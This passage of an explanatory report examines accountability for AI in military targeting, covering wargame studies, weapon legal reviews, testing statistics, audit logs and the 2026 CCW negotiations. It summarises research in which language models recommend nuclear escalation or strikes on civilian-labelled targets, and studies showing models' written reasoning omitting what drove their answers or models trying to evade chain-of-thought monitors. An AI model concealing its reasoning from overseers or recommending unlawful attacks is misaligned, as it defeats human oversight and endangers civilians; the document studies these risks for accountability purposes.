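Drinkall's simulation had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better than the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave national security experts and language models the same wargame, a fictional crisis between the United States and China in 2026. The players advised the American president in two moves. In the first, they recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. Their aims included limiting damage to an aircraft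 carrier group and avoiding escalation.

In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. An aggressive response is not necessarily unlawful, since it may hit only warships. The experts were disproportionately American, and the models are at least two years old. The comparison shows that a model can differ from the people it advises, but not that a current model is worse than they are.

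### Different answers to the same question

A model's average behaviour is a poor guide to a single recommendation if the next attempt would have produced a different one. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) examines how much the meaning of models' free-form answers varied. Some of the recommended actions had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than repeating it word for word.

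Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, which supplies military planning software, measured the same problem in eight newer models. They asked each question five times, reshuffling the possible answers each time. Their 76 escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The changing order of the options may explain some of this variation, but the researchers found that order had only small effects.

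Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states differ in their real nuclear policies.

An army could make some use of the inconsistency by having software request several summaries and flag any disagreement to the commander. In the second version of the bus case, the model's summary left out the notice about the bus service. Suppose the model would mention the notice in 30 per cent of attempts, and each omission was independent. The probability that at least one of five summaries would mention it is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Requesting more summaries would not help if the omission had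 the same cause every time, such as an instruction to keep the summary to four sentences.

### What the simulations leave out

The setting of a simulation strongly influences its results. Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. Length explains some of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 per cent chance on every turn would give about a 28 per cent chance of at least one use per game. The rest presumably comes from the scenarios, the opponents and the menus of actions. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half his menu with strikes may have encouraged attacks.

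A fixed list of options can also leave out sensible answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. In those cases, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions to one of them.

None of the simulations includes the people and checks that surround a real strike. Drinkall's models worked without a legal adviser, a commander who could refuse, or a no-strike list, which would have ruled out the hospital immediately. They were also ordinary versions of models that have since been replaced. His prompts asked them to run a country at war, a much larger role than Claude probably had in Maven.

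Military versions might be safer than public ones if developers train them on the law of armed conflict, or more dangerous if developers remove some of the caution built into public versions. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the tendencies he found would survive retraining, because it is hard to make a model unlearn them. Scale AI has adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military planning under the name Defense Llama. Llama 3.1's poor results are a reason to test Defense Llama, but they are not evidence of how it behaves.

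The biggest difference from the bus case is the kind of mistake. Drinkall's models chose targets that were labelled as civilian. In the bus case, the model described a civilian vehicle as a military one, so even a perfect preference for military targets would not have saved the passengers. These studies therefore measure which lawful or unlawful actions a model will recommend when it is given the facts. They provide little evidence of how often it gets the facts wrong, which is probably the greater danger in software that summarises intelligence.

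### Choosing a model as a decision about risk

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The exact figures may not carry over to real systems, but the conclusion requires only that models differ in ways that matter and that somebody can measure the difference before choosing.

The approvals in the American directive apply to weapons, so they probably don't cover a language model that only drafts plans or summaries. An army could still require one named official to sign for each model and each use before any legal review of the finished system. The official would record the exact version and the alternatives, how often each made serious errors on that task, and why the remaining risk was acceptable. If a civilian died after the official had chosen a model with four times the error rate of another, an investigator could ask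 what the army gained from that choice. The army might have had a good reason, for example that only the worse model could run without a connection to its supplier.

An official's signature should cover only the use that the official examined. Jensen and colleagues found that models which behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control, so there is no general ranking of safe models. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that even the same task needs a new test if the time allowed changes. A new version of the model would also need a new signature. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical matter, because the choice of a replacement for Claude in Maven also determines which mistakes its users will have to catch.

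The official cannot foresee a particular answer from a model that answers differently each time, but can find out how much the answers vary and decide whether that is acceptable for choosing targets. An official who never asked for the figure is accountable for not asking. The commander would remain responsible for approving the strike, but an investigator could now treat the model's error as a risk that someone had decided to take.

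## Testing a system before use and reconstructing what it did

An official can responsibly approve a model's error rate only if someone has measured it, and an investigator can review that approval later only if there are records of what the system did. International law requires part of this work before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, buys or adopts it.

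### The legal review of new weapons

Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments wanted an international body to do this, but the idea won little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Reviewers consider how the state expects to use the weapon, not every way a soldier might misuse it, and they can approve it with conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of those conditions. In the bus case, a condition might forbid using the munition on roads open to civilian traffic, and a commander who ignored it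 could hardly claim ignorance of the danger.

Article 36 does not say who should carry out the review. In Britain, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), it is done by military lawyers from the navy, army and air force who work outside the three services' chains of command. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when it commits to buying it, and when the weapon enters service. Two lawyers sign every review. Procurement staff must give the lawyers the trial results, which they list in footnotes. After the bus strike, those footnotes would show whether the lawyers had seen results from trials with buses.

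The lawyers also send each draft to the procurement team, which checks that they have understood the technology. This is sensible because few lawyers can judge a neural network, but it makes the lawyers depend on people who want to buy the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja add that manufacturers may hold much of the performance data, and that contracts and commercial secrecy can prevent the reviewers from seeing it.

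Most states seem to do much less. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 article that puts the number known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* calls implementation of Article 36 poor. The United States and Israel have not joined but review their weapons anyway, the United States as a matter of policy. Some states describe their procedures, and Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017) collects accounts from nine of them. The reviews themselves usually stay secret. A guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that other parties to the protocol can ask about a state's internal procedures, but those procedures don't show what the lawyers concluded about a particular weapon.

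### Whether decision-support software needs a review

An autonomous munition clearly needs a legal review. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find it less clear whether software that only informs people's decisions needs one. They report the Red Cross's position that such software is a means of warfare if it is part of a weapon platform, and a method of warfare if it influences how people use weapons. Buchan counts equipment as a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. On his view, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems need a review even though people make the final decisions, but navigation software does not.

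Countries differ in what they review. Britain's list includes software that processes target data, so it would probably cover the language model in the second version of the bus case. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Its lawyers would have to decide whether the model was an integral part of a weapon, which is doubtful as long as a commander reads the summary and makes a decision. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as one weapon because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

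A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) proposes avoiding these distinctions by reviewing "technologies of warfare", since the choice of software can affect an army's abilities as much as the choice of weapon. That seems right for software that helps choose targets, but the reviews would still need a limit, or they would extend to ordinary office software such as spreadsheets.

Passing a review would not rule out problems with how a system is used. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal requirements, because the main problem is how the army used them. They also argue that a system needs a new review when its use shifts, as Maven's did from analysing video to targeting. The British lawyers review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Buchan would require this only for material changes, which would not include making a drone lighter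 to save fuel.

### What clean trials can prove

*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) concludes that the unpredictability of AI is a problem for technical verification and validation, so lawyers need good trials to rely on. Suppose testers run the software *n* times, on cases drawn at random from the conditions it will face, and it never makes a serious error. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

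| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the software fails once, they need about 4,700 trials. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a heavily used system. Across the 13,000 targets that Maven reportedly helped to strike in Iran, that rate would mean about 13 mistakes.

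A low average failure rate can also hide a high failure rate for a rare type of vehicle. If 2 per cent of the vehicles in the trials are buses, 3,000 trials include only 60 buses, and even if none of those 60 trials fails, the failure rate for buses could still be nearly 5 per cent. The tester in the bus case could truthfully report that the munition failed less than once in 1,000 times, even if it would attack one bus in 25. The trials also have to be independent, because a hundred photographs of the same bus on the same morning provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a hundred.

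### New conditions and new versions

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If testers flew the munition over dry roads at noon, 3,000 trials without a failure give little reason to trust it in snow at dusk. An enemy may also change the conditions on purpose. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport.

Buchan warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to explain 3,000 clean trials if they were representative, but without a technical explanation nobody knows which changes in conditions matter. A classifier whose training pictures all showed troop carriers in muddy fields might have learned to recognise the mud, in which case it would do well until it mistook a bus in a muddy field for a troop carrier.

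Assaad and Dorsey argue that it is almost impossible to assemble test data that captures every aspect of a battlefield. A random sample would be enough, as in an opinion poll, but testers cannot take one from a war that has not started.

A model update weakens the result too, because an update that corrects one mistake may introduce others. The 3,000 trials strictly apply only to the old version. Testers can run the same cases on both versions and compare the results, but they will miss any new mistake that those cases don't trigger. Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is not enough, because machine learning models can change afterwards. Most language models do not learn from their users between updates, so an army can at least know when the model itself changes. The system around it may change more often, such as when an integrator rewrites the standing instructions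 or connects another database. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some of this software to buying a service rather than goods, and a procedure that reviews a finished product is poorly suited to a service.

### Testing a model that users can ask anything

Testers of the munition can count the traffic on a road and choose their trials to match. But an analyst can ask a language model about a file of any length, in any language, and may word the same question differently the next day. Before the system enters service, nobody has a list of these requests to sample from, so it is unclear what a representative test would be. Testers also have to run each request several times, because the same request can produce different answers.

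Scoring is slower as well, because someone has to compare each summary with its file and decide whether an omission mattered. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 summaries would take 750 hours, or nearly four weeks for five analysts. An army could spend that much time on a system that helps choose thousands of targets, but probably not on every small update.

Boulanin writes that empirical tests cannot account for every situation such a system might meet. An army could reduce the problem by allowing only a few fixed requests, such as one for the evidence for and against a vehicle being military. It could also check a random sample of real summaries every week. This would measure how the system performs in actual use, but someone might act on an error before the analysts found it.

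### Following the evidence after the bus strike

An investigator in the bus case would want the records in this table. The prompts and retrieved documents exist only in the second version.

| Record | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | The picture was too poor for anyone to recognise a bus |
| Software version | The army used a version that nobody had tested or reviewed |
| Settings | Someone lowered the threshold, widened the map area or limited the length of summaries |
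| Prompts | The analyst asked only for evidence that the vehicle was military |
| Retrieved documents | The bus notice never reached the model |
| Outputs | The software turned a doubtful result into a firm statement |
| Human edits | Someone deleted a warning or added a claim |
| Approvals | The commander approved the strike without opening the file, or had no time to |

In the first version, the best evidence was on board the munition: its last pictures and the classifier's scores. If the munition had no radio link, the explosion probably destroyed them. The launch station should still have a record of the map area, the target type, the threshold and the software version. If the threshold was lower than in the trials, the investigator can ask who lowered it without needing to understand neural networks.

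If another drone filmed the road, the investigator can run its pictures through an identical copy of the classifier. If the copy labels the bus a troop carrier, that would suggest the munition's software misclassified it too, and the investigator could then change the light or remove the dust in the pictures to find the cause. A correct label would suggest a steering failure instead: the munition may have been diving at a real troop carrier and hit the bus beside it. Neither result would be conclusive, because the munition filmed the road from a different angle. An army could add a crash-proof recorder or have the munition transmit its final picture before impact, but the enemy might recover the recorder, and could jam or trace the transmission.

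The second version leaves much more evidence because the summary and the file are on the army's own computers. The log might show that the commander opened the summary at 17.52, approved the strike at 17.53 and never opened the file. The edit history would show that the word "confirmed" came from the model, not the analyst.

The missing bus notice is harder to explain. In many systems, search software retrieves the passages that seem relevant and gives the language model only those, not the whole file. The search may have missed the notice, for example because it used English terms and the notice was in the local language. The investigator would then question the integrator that built the search. If the notice was in the prompt but the model left it out of the summary, the investigator would question the developer, the officials who approved the model and whoever limited the length of the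 summaries. The summary could be identical in both cases, so the investigator needs a log of the retrieved passages to tell which one occurred.

To find out why the model left out the notice, the investigator can repeat the request many times, changing one thing at a time. If the notice appears in 5 of 100 summaries with a four-sentence limit and in 80 of 100 without it, the limit is a likely cause. This experiment requires the original version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. An exact replay is even harder, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change the text even if the investigator switches off the random choice of tokens.

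### Whether a model's reasons can be trusted

The model has no memory of the calculation that led it to leave out the notice, so asking it why, though quicker, would only produce newly generated text. Even engineers can read every number inside the model and still not know why it produced the word "confirmed".

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can preserve it. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, because it was part of the input when the model generated its answer. But it can leave out what determined the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave plausible arguments for A and hardly ever mentioned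 the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models built to reason at length multiple-choice questions with added hints, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an investigator should not take detailed reasoning as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

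In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Such tracing could eventually help investigators, but it is laborious even for a simple sum.

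Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, are more optimistic in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argue that a model can use a simple hint without writing about it, but may need to write out steps to solve a hard problem, and those steps then have to contain much of the real calculation. In their experiments, models working on such problems needed considerable help to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

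Leaving out a bus notice is probably closer to the simple case, since a model does not need written steps to omit something. Suppliers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, and newer ones may do better, but that would need testing. An investigator can still treat the reasoning as a lead. If it describes the notice as out of date, the investigator can change the date on the notice, repeat the request and see whether the notice appears in the summary.

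### Logs, memory and secrecy

With good logs, the error in the second version of the bus case might be easier to explain than the same error by a human analyst, whose reasoning is also opaque. An investigator would have to ask the analyst, perhaps a year later, why the summary did not mention the buses. The analyst might have forgotten, or might sincerely remember something that never happened. The Vincennes crew's reports about the airliner, for instance, contradicted the ship's recordings. A log can preserve the exact words on the commander's screen and the second at which the commander approved the strike. Investigators can also rerun an AI system 100 times with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a human analyst.

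This advantage depends on the army keeping an audit trail, a record that lets someone else check each step. Blanchard and Bruun consider these trails relevant to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. They warn that relying on AI early in the targeting process may make it harder to see how an army decided to use force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of records showing who authorised each engagement and under which legal instrument, and a software lock that blocks engagements outside the mission plan. In the bus case, such a record would quickly lead to the commander. Unless it also included the prompts and the retrieved documents, it could make the commander even easier to scapegoat.

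The investigator also has to know that nobody has altered the log. Software can give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. This works only if someone outside the unit holds a copy, since a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code. The codes also cannot recover anything the system never recorded, including what the commander understood. A commander who had a file open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or been on the phone.

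An army may have excellent records and refuse to release them. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that weapon reviews inherently involve classified material about how weapons perform. Secrecy can be justified, because an enemy who knew the munition's threshold and training images could disguise its vehicles better, and releasing an intercepted call would reveal whose phone the army was monitoring. But classification can also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

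Secrecy also keeps the evidence from people who could interpret it. Anthropic's engineers understand Claude better than anyone but cannot see what military users ask it. The army's investigators can see the prompts but may not know how to test the model, and the families' lawyers may have neither the records nor the expertise. An independent investigator with a security clearance and access to the developer's engineers could examine everything and publish the findings without revealing the intercepts. Goussac and Liivoja argue that states should be open about how they carry out legal reviews, even if the results must stay secret. Outsiders could then learn whether a state requires trials with buses, but not whether the munition passed them.

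Classifying the log can hurt the accused as well. A log showing that the bus notice never reached the model may be the commander's best defence, but a court may not let the commander use it in public.

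## Proposed rules on human control and responsibility

An army's own policy mostly determines how well it tests its software and keeps its logs. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols prohibit or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have agreed on principles and on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on any new obligation.

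### The 2019 principle on accountability

In August 2018, experts from dozens of countries agreed on ten possible guiding principles. The second, quoted in VOA's *Group* (2018), is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The parties endorsed a list of eleven principles in 2019. The principle on human responsibility applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use.

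In the first version of the bus case, where the munition mistakes the bus for a troop carrier, the principle does not allow the ministry to answer the families by saying that the software chose the bus. But it does not identify the person who must answer instead. The operator, the commander, the tester and the developer could all endorse the principle and each still blame one of the others.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that the commander "remains accountable" when a machine kills. That is a good rule for deciding whom to question first, but a criminal court would still acquit a commander who had made an honest mistake.

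The second version, in which the commander relies on a language model's summary, satisfies the principle almost automatically because a person approved the strike. A ministry could even cite the principle to put all the blame on that person, since the principle forbids officials to pass responsibility to software but not to people of lower rank.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. The claim is persuasive for blame and punishment, which usually require that a person could have acted differently. But it is too strong for compensation, because a state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual had much control.

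### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "set of elements" for an instrument. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The negotiators began 2026 with a draft from the previous December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it.

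The table applies the main measures in that draft to the bus case. The last column is hypothetical, because the draft covered only weapons that can attack without human intervention.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Munition that mistakes the bus | The same measure applied to the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the target types, area, duration and number of attacks | The commander has to keep the munition off the bus route or justify using it there | The army limits how many targets one commander approves in an hour |
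| Have a person assess the legal obligations | Someone weighs the risk to civilian traffic before the launch | The commander checks the file as well as the summary |
| Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-destruction | A timer limits the search, but without a radio link nobody can save this bus | The pilot can call off the strike, if someone finds the notice in time |
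| Test in realistic simulations | Trials include buses, dust and poor light | Trials include files with contradictory evidence |
| Provide understandable displays and training | The operator knows that the software confuses buses with troop carriers | The screen shows the classifier's middling score |
| Reduce automation bias | Has little effect after the launch | The commander reads the raw reports first |
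| Investigate and report incidents | The army has to examine the strike | The army has to examine the strike |

Several of these measures fit the second version at least as well as the first. Automation bias, for example, matters most when a person still decides whether to accept a recommendation.

Under the draft, states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable and that incidents are investigated internally, but they only "should" test weapons, train people and limit the area of use. A ministry that skipped the trials with buses would not break a rule, because testing is only recommended.

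The text became weaker during the final week. In den Bosch presented a revised version on 3 September. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also replaced a duty to ensure understanding with a duty to ensure that something "can be understood". In the bus case, a ministry could meet the new duty by putting the munition's error rate in a manual, even if the commander never opened it.

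The text changed again before its adoption. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed other subjects that still needed work, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and how to implement accountability in practice. The United States was much more positive, praising the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance, and said that the group had needed more time for the rest.

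According to Italy, the adopted text allows people to exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". That seems to answer the chair's 2025 question to delegations, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, about whether people could exercise control before the weapon selected a target. If they can, the commander in the first version controlled the munition by choosing the map area and the hour, although nobody saw the bus. An investigator could ask whether those choices were careful enough, but could not object merely because the munition had no radio link.

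Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the report's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard. On that reading, the report closes no gap by itself, because it forbids nothing that was previously lawful. It may still help the families indirectly, because a court deciding which precautions were feasible could look at measures that every major military power in the group accepted. Türkiye presumably made its statement to discourage courts from using the report this way.

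### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft that the chair circulated in July but wanted stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. It also proposes adding a rule that the remaining autonomous weapons may only target objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

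The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Hinds added a moral objection, that an algorithm should not determine who lives, and told NPR that better technology could not fix this. The objection would therefore apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

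The second restriction deals with objects that change their use. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. A weapon that attacks any vehicle seen carrying soldiers might still hit the bus. Tanks don't raise this problem because they remain military objects regardless of their recent use.

Neither proposal would have saved the passengers in the first version of the bus case. The commander set the munition to attack armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and the target profile did not represent people. The munition mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle. The restriction would reduce such mistakes only to the extent that armour is easier to recognise than other targets.

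A prohibition already in the draft fits the case better. It forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. With the opening section's invented figures, a third of the munition's attacks on a busy road would hit civilian vehicles. A commander with the test report could anticipate this harm, but could limit it only by choosing a smaller area, a shorter flight or an emptier road. The choice of place is therefore part of what violates the prohibition. The prohibition is less useful if nobody measured the error rate and everyone honestly thought the munition was safe.

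The proposed bans would, however, be easier to enforce than a duty to use good judgement. Investigators could find a forbidden target profile in a captured weapon's code, as Ukrainian specialists say they found the list of targets in the Russian drones. They would not need to wait for a death or prove what a commander was thinking.

### The Pentagon's directive

The American directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, closes part of the accountability gap by making particular officials responsible for tests, approvals and training. Breaking it can end a career, but because it is internal policy, it gives victims' families no right to sue. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the required review by senior officials in cases of urgent military need.

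The government can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress or other countries. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. Even if the 2023 text still applies, it would not cover the second version of the bus case, because a commander chose the target and a pilot fired an ordinary missile, so there was no autonomous weapon to approve.

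### Why states disagree about a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the general law leaves too much unresolved. According to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026), the Red Cross thinks that this law does not adequately cover the specific risks of these weapons. Austria wants to avoid differing national interpretations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the erosion of accountability among the dangers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office has warned that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

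Supporters also point to current wars. NPR cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. That shows how deadly cheap drones are, but it is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because people still controlled these drones.

The United States replies that international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war, and prefers voluntary guidelines. Its position hardened over the six months before September, according to a diplomat quoted in Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), and it formally approached at least six governments for support. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. India fears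 that rules will fall behind the technology or stigmatise it. Türkiye does not want to share source code or training data.

The convention's parties have acted preventively before, banning blinding lasers in 1995 when armies had made little use of them. But few armies thought they needed those lasers, and a ban on lasers designed to blind people is simpler than a rule about software that might guide almost any weapon.

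Existing law already covers the basic duties. For example, deliberately attacking a civilian bus is unlawful without a new treaty. The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing on accountability, because criminal law does not cover a commander who was merely careless, and no general rule specifies which weapons trials a ministry must run or which records it must keep.

A treaty like the December draft would not make carelessness a crime either, but it could still help the families' claim against the state. If a binding rule required realistic tests and the ministry had run none, the passengers' government could prove a breach without showing that the commander's mistake was unreasonable. Skipping the tests would not be a legal breach under voluntary guidelines or a treaty that kept the word "should".

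### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties hold a review conference every five years. At the December 2021 conference, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, but negotiations did not open, and Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The conference allowed ten more days of discussion in 2022.

By August 2026 the majority had the experts' draft to work from. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of the total. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government could block the resolution, but it does not oblige anyone to negotiate. Supporting it is also easier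 than accepting a particular prohibition.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Its chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, and the United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating first and deciding later whether the result would be legally binding. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

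At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The compromise uses the chair's timetable, and its position on legal force is closest to the European proposal.

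Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. Anna Hehir, a campaigner at the Future of Life Institute, warned that the weapons would spread in the meantime, since even individuals can buy or build some of them.

The mandate goes further than the 2021 one because the group now has a deadline and an agreed text. But the states that refused binding rules this year can refuse them again in 2028, and they have little reason to compromise because decisions require consensus. They could also accept a binding protocol that only repeats existing law.

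The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the Red Cross's bans, but it would not bind the armies most likely to launch the munition. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned the preparatory meeting against moving them outside the convention because holding talks in several forums could deepen divisions.

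### Software that only recommends targets

The December draft covers a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks. Delegations argued over such wording for years. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes two days of discussion about it in one week.

Before the adoption in September, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the final version applies to a system based on what it can do, not what engineers designed it to do. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a category within which the weapon selects the objects to attack. In the first version of the bus case, the operator entered the category "armoured vehicles" and the munition selected what to attack, so the rules would cover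 the munition.

The proposed rules would not cover the second version. The classifier and language model helped identify and select the vehicle, but the commander approved the target and the pilot fired the missile. Even if the software described every bus in the region as a troop carrier, it would fall outside the definition as long as a person approved each strike.

This gives armies an incentive to avoid the restrictions on autonomous weapons by adding a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each attack and approves them all. The chair's emphasis on capability might prevent this where a unit can switch off the approval step and the weapon will attack anyway, but not where the weapon cannot attack until a pilot presses a button.

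There are still good reasons to limit the bans to autonomous weapons. Existing law applies fully to the commander, whom investigators can question about a particular decision. A definition that included all software used in targeting would also cover maps and spreadsheets, and would make consensus even less likely. But these reasons do not justify applying the duties to test software, train its users and investigate its failures only to autonomous weapons, since those duties would be just as useful for a language model.

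The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It expressly covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It calls for rigorous testing, documentation that defence staff can audit, and training that reduces automation bias. A ministry that followed it would have tested the model on contradictory files and warned the commander about omissions. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no body checks whether governments follow it.

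A separate series of summits on responsible military AI produced the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. Its principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines covers military AI in general, including language models. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not, and it is not legally binding. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign the final declaration.

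Binding law on AI in general does not help either. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Some countries' legal reviews cover targeting software, but the main binding rules for the second version of the bus case are still the older ones on distinction, proportionality and precautions. These require the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, but they do not specify how thoroughly a machine-written summary must be checked.

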